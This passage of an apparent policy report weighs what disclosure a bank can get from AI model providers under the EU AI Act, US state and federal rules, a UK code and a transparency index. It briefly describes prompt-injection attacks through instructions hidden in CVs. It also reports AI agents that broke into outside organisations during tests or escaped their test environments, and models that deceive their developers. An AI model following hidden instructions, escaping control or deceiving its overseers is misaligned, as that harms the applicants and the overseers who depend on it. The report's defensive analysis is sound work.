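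A provider could also object that a full test report would reveal trade secrets. The report could expose how its filters work, and a list of successful attacks would help others repeat them. Article 53(7) partly addresses this by requiring recipients to keep the documentation confidential, and the Code adds that they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity. However, a provider with thousands of business customers could reasonably expect one of them to leak it. The objection is much weaker if the provider discloses only a single number. If it told the bank that hidden instructions succeeded in 3% of attempts, an attacker who obtained that figure would gain very little.

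The provider could also argue that the bank doesn't need the provider's test results. Article 15 applies to the finished system, including its mailbox and applicant database, and a test of the bare model can't establish how that system behaves, so the bank must run its own tests in any case. This argument is persuasive for prompt injection but fails for poisoning, because the bank has no adequate test for it.

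The main requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment won't apply until 2 December 2027, because a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Until then, a provider can reply that the bank has no Article 15 obligation that it needs the information to meet. But the requirement to give a good understanding of the model doesn't depend on the high-risk rules and already applies. A bank that builds a system in 2026 to use for years also has to design it for the 2027 rules, and it can't easily replace the model at the last moment.

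The duty probably covers a summary of the known weaknesses that matter for the planned use, including roughly how often the main attacks succeed and what the provider did about poisoning. It probably doesn't cover full test reports or working attack prompts. This is only an estimate, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning of the Act. The bank should ask for the summary, relying on both parts of the broad standard, but its project plan shouldn't depend on the answer.

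Whichever reading is right, a national authority that is checking a high-risk system can ask the AI Office to obtain documentation from the provider of the underlying model. The bank's regulator could therefore judge the CV system using facts about candidate A that the bank has never seen.

### The open-source exemption

Everything so far assumes that the provider owes the documentation in the first place. Article 53(2) releases some providers of open models from it.

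The exemption applies only if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission's FAQ adds that the release must be "without monetisation", so a provider that charges for the model may not qualify. Models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, never qualify.

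A model can be open-weight without being open-source in this sense. Some providers let anyone download their weights but forbid certain uses, and the Model Documentation Form lists such licences in a separate, less permissive category. A provider that restricts use seems to fall outside the exemption, so it would have to give the bank all the Annex XII information. If candidate B's licence were open-source in this sense, its provider would not have to give the bank any of it.

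An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The bank would also hold the weights, so it could run any test on them without asking permission or keeping to a supplier's usage limits. But the provider need not publish how it tested the model. If it is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there, so the bank might have no one to contact.

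The exemption doesn't reduce the bank's own duties. Before choosing candidate B, the bank should read the licence and check whether the model is classified as having systemic risk, because the licence and that status largely determine what the provider must disclose.

### When fine-tuning makes an organisation a provider

The bank might want to improve candidate B by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on the bank's old recruitment files. This would change the model, so the bank might worry about taking on the duties of the model's provider.

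Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The bank would use far less. Suppose the original provider trained candidate B on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. Computation for a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text it processes, so the bank would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Its 50,000 applications a year, at 1,000 tokens each, come to 50 million tokens. The bank would need 100,000 times as much text, or 100,000 passes through the same CVs.

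An organisation that did cross the threshold would have to document only the changes it made to the model and the new data it used.

The threshold spares thousands of small developers a heavy burden, but it leaves a gap in the information buyers receive. As Microsoft and Nvidia warned, fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in protections, using a tiny fraction of the original computation. Suppose an adapter fine-tunes candidate B for recruitment and offers the result for download. Under the guidelines, the adapter is not the provider of a new model, so it has no Article 53 duty to document what it changed. The original provider's documentation, if any, describes the model before the change. A bank that picks the adapted version because it ranks CVs better could therefore have no legally required account of the model it is running.

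### Models with systemic risk

The Act imposes further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model that used less. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. If Candidate A is one of the leading commercial models, it very likely falls into this class.

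Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on.

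Documented attack tests should therefore exist for candidate A, and the provider can't tell the bank that it never ran any. But the Act requires these tests to find systemic risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind, among them chemical and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The duty to protect the model mainly concerns theft and misuse, so a provider could satisfy Article 55 without ever testing how the model responds to a sentence hidden in a CV.

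Most of the information these duties produce goes to the AI Office. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories send the Office a report on each model's risks and the measures against them. They publish a summary only if, and to the extent, needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive details.

| Output | AI Office | Public | The bank, as downstream provider |
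|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI technical documentation, including evaluation results | On request; national authorities can ask through the Office | No duty to publish | No express right |
| Annex XII information | On request | Voluntary | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| Summary of training content | Yes, as a public document | Yes | Yes, as a public document |
| Adversarial tests and risk assessments for models with systemic risk | Yes | A summary, in some cases | No express right beyond what is public |
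| Serious incident reports for models with systemic risk | Yes; national authorities where appropriate | No general duty | No express right |

The row on incidents may be the most troubling for a customer. If someone found a way to make candidate A reveal other people's data, and the provider judged the incident serious, Article 55 would require the provider to tell the AI Office without undue delay, but would not require it to warn the bank. Data protection law has its own rules on telling customers about leaks of personal data, but these would not cover an attack that distorted rankings without exposing anyone's details. The bank would need a contract clause requiring the provider to warn it.

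### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market from that date, but for the first year nobody could punish a breach. The AI Office spent that year helping providers, and it had promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met every commitment.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules through the AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million. National authorities supervise most other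 AI systems, and the bank would normally answer to one of them for the CV system.

Heavy fines may be rare at first. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if the dialogues do not settle its concerns. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted that corrective orders would outnumber major fines in the first year. He thought a fine was a smaller risk than an order to stop using a system until someone could prove it complied. Such an order could harm the bank even if it had done nothing wrong. If the Commission had candidate A withdrawn from the market, the CV system would stop working, much as it would have under the American order of June 2026.

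A provider that placed its model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. A bank that builds on such a model might receive the Annex XII information only four months before its own high-risk obligations begin. The bank should therefore ask each provider when it placed its model on the EU market.

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests to AI companies. Accounts differ on the details, including the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more credible because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler's firm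 also represents model providers before the authorities, so he was probably closer to the events.

It is less clear which companies received which questions. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, also gives a total of more than 30, without a breakdown, and cites a Commission spokesman as saying the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mondaq describes two separate sets of questions. It says that those on copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues, and that those on safety and security went to a group the Commission has not named, which included developers of some of the most advanced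 models.

Other reports fit Mondaq's version better. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that the requests did not cover every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. Most likely, the Commission sent questions on copyright and training data to many providers and questions on security to fewer. The bank can't judge candidate A by either set of questions, because the Commission has not named the recipients and a provider that received no questions may have been talking to the AI Office for months.

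Mondaq and AFP do not report that the Commission asked about the documentation providers owe to companies like the bank, though it may have. For now, copyright and the safety of the most advanced models seem to be getting most of the attention. A downstream provider that thinks a model's provider has broken the rules can complain to the Commission.

Since then, the Commission has focused on the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both companies and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. "Investigating" may overstate it, since an information request is only a step before a possible formal investigation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter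 #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for more information about how many incidents there had been, how far they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security practices in response. No formal proceedings or fine against a model provider under these rules appear to have become public by early December 2026.

Uuk also reports on an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. Until then, a provider's statement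 that its model passed its tests will often be unverified, even when the AI Office has it on file.

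## What American, British and other rules require providers to disclose

The AI Act entitles a company that builds on a model to some information about it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish some facts and report others to state officials. The bank can read what is published but has no right to the rest. American federal purchasing rules come closer to what the bank needs, but they protect only government agencies, and a British code comes closest, but it is voluntary.

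### California's reports and frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. If candidate A is a small, cheap model from a famous company, it may fall below the computing threshold, and SB 53 would then require no report on it.

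A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card, the longer report that many providers publish with a model.

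Large developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover cybersecurity, but only the protection of unreleased weights against theft and tampering. For candidate B, this required content stops being relevant once the bank can download the model.

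SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so candidate B's developer would have to publish a report if the model is large enough. But SB 53 is unlikely to fill the gap left by the EU's open-source exemption, because the models that exemption covers are normally too small for SB 53. A model above SB 53's threshold is presumed to have systemic risk under the AI Act, and the exemption doesn't cover such models.

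Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, so readers at least know that something is missing.

### Incident reports that customers won't see

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

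Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly here, as the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

If a hidden instruction made the CV system e-mail the details of all 50,000 of the bank's applicants to a stranger, the provider would almost certainly not have to report the incident. Losses would have to average $20,000 per applicant to reach the property threshold, and the incident would also have to fit one of the listed kinds of conduct.

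The bank wouldn't see a report even if the provider filed one, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year, starting on 1 January 2027. From this, the bank could learn that serious incidents had occurred, but not whether candidate A was involved.

### New York's version, from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and criticised its broad obligations in an accompanying memorandum. Later amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's.

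The transparency report has the same contents as California's. The safety framework covers the same ten subjects, but a developer has to describe "in detail" how it handles them, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This could lead to fuller documents, though a regulator would have to decide how much detail is enough.

New York also requires large developers to file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must say who they are, who owns them and whom officials can contact, and they must renew it at least every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. The bank could use this list to check whether candidate A's provider accepts that the law applies to it.

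The office can also consider further reporting or publication rules, including rules on information after an incident. It doesn't have to make developers publish what went wrong and which models were affected, but a rule requiring this would help customers more than the rest of the Act.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law does not require audits. Another Assembly analysis calls the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

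Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require independent audits of these developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from companies' own statements towards independent verification.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving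 it.

These safeguards are useful but incomplete, since the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The larger limitation for the bank is that the audit covers only compliance with the law's own requirements, including whether the developer follows its safety framework. If a developer promised to have outsiders test every model for help with biological weapons and then skipped a test, the auditor should report it. But the auditor would have no reason to test a model with white text in a CV unless the framework had promised such a test. The report must still include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which could help the bank judge how well the company is run.

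The audits will also come too late for the bank's first decision, because the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit start in 2028, after the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to the CV system. The duty to publish transparency reports has no separate start date, so it seems to start with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. Illinois requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let a customer with many suppliers compare them automatically.

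| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
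| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty for the main breaches | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the penalties in the last row. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, so a customer can't sue a developer under these laws for publishing a poor report. The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the AI Act.

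Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models operate across the country. That seems right for public documents, since a developer is unlikely to write a different report for each state. But the standard may not last, because the Trump administration has promoted a single federal law in place of separate state rules.

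### Whether public safety reports help an ordinary customer

Supporters of these laws could argue that the reports help customers indirectly. A company that publishes its testing process, lets outsiders examine its models and has a plan for incidents probably takes other kinds of security seriously. The bank also has more reason to believe a statement that could cost the company money if it is misleading. The laws let developers put the required information in a system card, which encourages them to keep publishing system cards, and these can contain results that no statute requires.

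The laws' definitions weaken this argument. The ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A provider that exaggerated its model's resistance to prompt injection might breach a contract or some other law, but it wouldn't normally breach this ban.

Two models with very different weaknesses could also have nearly identical reports. Suppose hidden instructions succeeded in 10% of attempts against one model and 0.1% against another. If the bank received 50 CVs containing such instructions a year, as assumed earlier, it would expect five successful attacks a year on the first model and one every 20 years on the second. Both developers could truthfully report a low risk of catastrophe, and neither would have to disclose how often these attacks succeed.

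There is some overlap when a model acts as an agent. An assessment of whether a model might evade its operator's control could describe how it behaves with tools, which is relevant to the CV system because it would have a mailbox. But a model can stay within its developer's control in every such test and still obey a stranger's instruction, since it may treat that instruction as part of its job.

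The sceptics have the better case for the CV system. The bank can treat a missing or careless report as a warning about the provider. A good report can support the bank's judgement of how the provider is managed, and an Illinois audit could add outside evidence of this from 2028. Neither the report nor the audit would meet the tier 3 requirement for attack tests on the system with every tool connected.

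### Federal purchasing as a second route

The US government can also obtain information as a customer, by refusing to buy from companies that don't supply it. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It tells agencies to write contracts that protect government data and to avoid depending on one vendor. Vendors may not train publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent.

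A further memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, concerns large language models. It tells agencies to ask vendors for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- instructions and other resources for users
- a way for users to report problems with the model's output

Agencies can ask for more, including information on how the vendor evaluated the model. The memorandum is meant to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, so an agency could collect all four items without receiving any attack success rates. Most of this material is already public or available to any business customer.

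The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has gone into more detail. Its first draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), referred to M-25-22 for its definition of American AI systems. The draft would have barred AI components from foreign companies, as Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) explains. It would also have made contractors disclose how a model was trained and what its limitations were, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). This disclosure requirement would have been an American counterpart to parts of Annex XII.

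After contractors objected, GSA's revised draft of June 2026 replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models and let contractors keep trade secrets out of their documentation, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only if the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause does not cover contractors that use a model only in their own back office.

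MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* sets out what a contractor must then supply:

- notice of a security incident that may affect government data, within 72 hours of discovering it, followed by daily updates until the contractor resolves it
- notice of any material breach of the clause, within 72 hours of learning of it
- disclosure of whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements
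- a summary of the recorded steps, such as searches and actions, that the system takes between a request and its answer, and an audit trail that administrators can retrieve

If a CV-ranking system bought under this clause sent an odd invitation, the agency could use the audit trail to trace the system's steps. The trail might show that the system had opened one CV, searched the applicant database and then sent the message. The contractor would not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. MeriTalk's account of the clause includes no duty to disclose training methods or the results of attack tests.

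Like the bank, the contractor in this example has built a system on somebody else's model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that such a contractor remains responsible even when it doesn't control the model, and may depend on the provider to learn about changes, incidents and foreign modifications. It therefore has to pass the relevant duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. It can use their written attestations, audit reports and security certifications to show that it checked these subcontractors.

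This works less well for open-weight models. The contractors' association PSC (2026) told GSA that the June draft's rules for passing on duties were unworkable for the developers of such models. PSC represents companies that want lighter obligations, but the problem is real, because a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may have no contract with the companies that use them and no way of knowing where the copies run. Under the final clause, a developer whose weights run entirely on the contractor's machines would probably have no duties, because it never handles government data.

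None of this gives the European bank any rights, but a provider that has agreed to warn American contractors about incidents within 72 hours can't easily claim that such warnings are impossible. The bank would have to negotiate the same promise in its own contract, and financial regulation also sets some of that contract's terms.

The federal government's 2026 review of models before release is of little use to customers because the government has not published its criteria. The bank could learn that a model had been reviewed, but not what the reviewers tested or what would have counted as a failure.

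### The British code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Unlike the state laws, it deals directly with attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection.

The code contains 13 principles and assigns tasks to several roles, including developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy one in their own organisation. The bank would be the CV system's operator and, because it builds the system, also a developer. The provider of either candidate model would be a developer upstream of the bank.

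The code calls for developers to document security-relevant facts and make the documentation available to system operators. These facts include the sources of the training data, the model's intended scope and limitations, its guardrails and the ways it might fail. Annex XII covers some of the same subjects but doesn't list guardrails or possible failures.

Developers should also share their security test findings with system operators to inform the operators' own testing. Under the AI Act, the bank could only try to claim this information through the broad standard of a "good understanding" of the model. The code doesn't require a provider to share every successful attack prompt, so a provider could reasonably offer a summary, such as the share of hidden instructions that worked.

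Under the code, a developer that finds a threat it can't resolve should tell system operators, so that they can plan for it. Prompt injection is one example. If candidate A's provider told the bank that the model often followed instructions hidden in scanned pages, the bank could convert every CV to visible text or remove the mailbox.

The code calls for developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available, so that recipients can check those components. The EU's Model Documentation Form, by contrast, marks evidence of a model's authenticity as for the authorities only.

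Finally, developers should notify system operators of security updates and help them evaluate changes to a model. They might offer early access to a new version, or let customers choose which version an API uses. Either would let the bank run its test CVs on the new version before relying on it.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard requires much the same information from developers as the code does. Its main advantage for the bank is that it can cite a numbered requirement in a tender and ask the provider to show how it complies. Such a standard doesn't bind a provider by itself, but a contract that refers to it can.

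### Japan's guidance for developers

The Japanese government's *AI Guidelines for Business*, first published in 2024, distinguish AI developers from the AI providers that put a model into a product or service, and from the businesses that use the result. Under the guidelines, developers should pass on information about technical characteristics, safety measures, foreseeable risks, intended uses, and the causes of malfunctions. The guidelines are not binding, so a Japanese bank would have little more power than a European one to insist on an answer, but they support the bank's view that this is ordinary information for a business customer to request.

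### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who receives the information | Security content | What a business customer can demand under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public: reports and frameworks. State: incidents | Catastrophic risk; protection of unreleased weights | Nothing beyond what is public |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public: reports and frameworks. State: incidents and ownership | As in California | Nothing beyond what is public |
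| Illinois, SB 315 | Public: reports, frameworks and redacted audits. State: incidents and ownership | As in California, plus an outside view of internal controls | Nothing beyond what is public |
| OMB memoranda | Federal agencies | Protection of government data; general documentation, with no required attack results | Nothing, unless it is a federal agency |
| GSA contract clause | Federal agencies; contractors may obtain information from subcontractors | Incidents, foreign modifications, model changes and audit trails | Nothing, unless it is part of a covered federal contract |
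| Federal pre-release review | Federal government | Unknown, because the criteria are unpublished | Nothing |
| UK code and ETSI standard | System operators and other recipients of a model | Test findings, unresolved threats, failure modes, hashes and updates | Nothing, unless its contract includes them |
| Japan's guidelines | Companies that build on or use AI | Safety measures, foreseeable risks and malfunctions | Nothing, unless its contract includes them |

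## What providers publish and what they leave out

Few of these rules entitle the bank to information about attacks, so its assessment has to start with what providers choose to publish. The most detailed survey of that material is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at several American universities have produced since 2023. ("Foundation model" means much the same as general-purpose AI model.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators.

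### How the Transparency Index works

The researchers scored each company on its flagship model as of May 2025. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including tests for risks, and 36 concern how the company distributes and monitors it. Each indicator is worth one point.

Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched company websites, model cards and papers, and used an AI agent, which found material they had missed. Ten more companies did not take part. Some, including Microsoft and Nvidia, declined, and the rest did not reply. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

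Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89%. The companies then had a week to give a first response, and the exchanges that followed raised the companies' average score by almost ten points.

A company earns a point for disclosing something, so the bank should not read the point as a mark for security. A provider that reported 30% of attacks getting past its safeguards would earn the same point as one that reported 0.3%. In some cases, a company could earn a point by admitting that it lacked the information and naming whoever held it.

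### The scores, and why the fall from 2024 is smaller than it looks

| Company | Model | Weights | Report written by | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 | −5 |
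| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |
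| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Some companies did become more secretive, but most of the 17-point fall has other causes, although the title of a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), presents it as a trend.

The researchers rewrote most of the test, keeping nine indicators unchanged, revising 36 and adding 55. Several indicators became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

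The set of companies also changed. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points. That fall came from Meta and Mistral, as the other seven rose slightly on average. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down.

Even Mistral's sharp drop in score is hard to interpret, because the company wrote its own report in 2024, on an open-weight model, while the researchers wrote the 2025 report, on a closed one. Reports by the researchers averaged 25 points and those by companies 54, partly because a company can disclose things that nobody could have found by searching. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, adds that only 30% of the companies approached agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. That drop may be better evidence of growing secrecy than the scores are.

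A few changes are hard to dismiss because the same company was answering the same question. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models, although its cloud service still gives each model a lifecycle stage. The bank would want the notice and migration time Amazon described in 2024, since a new version could rank the same CVs differently.

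Encouragingly for business customers, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, more than twice the average of the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies building on a model take on its risks, and so ask harder questions than consumers would. But Amazon scored only 39, so these questions don't always lead to a high score.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is a weaker indicator of how much a company discloses. Signatories scored 11 points higher on average than the other companies, but only about four points higher if IBM is excluded. The Code also appeared halfway through the scoring, so it had little time to affect the results.

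### What companies disclose about security

| Information disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Change log and terms of use | 13 |
| Kinds of risk considered during development | 9 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Kinds of safeguard added in the later stages of training | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
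| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of safeguards | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies were much more willing to describe what they do than to show how well it works. Eight listed their safeguards, for example, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence that the safeguards had an effect. The bank could not learn from such descriptions whether an instruction hidden in a CV would succeed.

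The last row matters because a model that has seen the test questions during training can do well on the test and badly on anything new. A provider might report that its model resisted every attack in a public collection, but if that collection was in the training data, the result would be weak evidence that the model could resist a new attack written by an applicant.

IBM gave a useful answer by publishing scores for seven kinds of harm, on a scale where higher is better. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87. The lowest was for leaking personal information, so the bank would know to test for leaks with particular care. But IBM labelled these results as coming from Granite 3.0, and the Index scored Granite 3.3, so a bank that copied the figures into its file would be recording the behaviour of an earlier version.

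Companies did better on advice to the people who build on their models. They earned 75% of the points on average, the highest share for any major group, on five indicators that include recommended defences against attack. They earned only 43% on what happens after release, which covers rewards for finding flaws, ways to report them, and disclosure of incidents. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned no points in this area. A later review by Partnership on AI found that providers voluntarily report some security incidents, privately and publicly, so the bank should at least ask whether it can receive the private reports.

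Naming an outside evaluator does not establish that the evaluation was independent. Some of the experts who assessed companies' safety practices for the *AI Safety Index* (2025) said that the external reviewers companies use are not truly independent. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. If candidate A's provider names the firm that tested the model, the bank should ask who paid the firm and whether the firm could publish without approval.

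There is little sign that testing disclosures improved much in the following months. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few report results on responsible AI benchmarks. Developers have more reason to publish capability results because these help sell a model, while responsible AI results can embarrass them.

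### Why open weights do not guarantee disclosure

The five developers with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points for disclosure and the eight with closed ones averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30, less than the closed developers. These three were arguably the most prominent open-weight developers of 2025, so a bank looking for a candidate B would very likely have considered one of their models.

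A company can publish a model's weights without disclosing what it did to make the model. Once it decides to publish the weights, it only has to upload them, but disclosure requires staff to write down what the company did and lawyers to approve it. Only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model.

### Two closed providers and one open-weight developer on ten questions

The table uses the Index's scores to compare Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on ten questions that a customer's security team would ask. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are closed, while DeepSeek's is open-weight. "Answered" means the company met the relevant indicators, "partly" means it met some of them or left a gap, and "absent" means it met none.

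| Question | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | DeepSeek (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did risk tests before release find? | Answered | Answered | Absent |
| What were the test conditions, in enough detail to repeat the tests? | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Which outside parties evaluated the risks? | Answered | Answered | Absent |
| How well do the model's safeguards work? | Answered | Answered | Absent |
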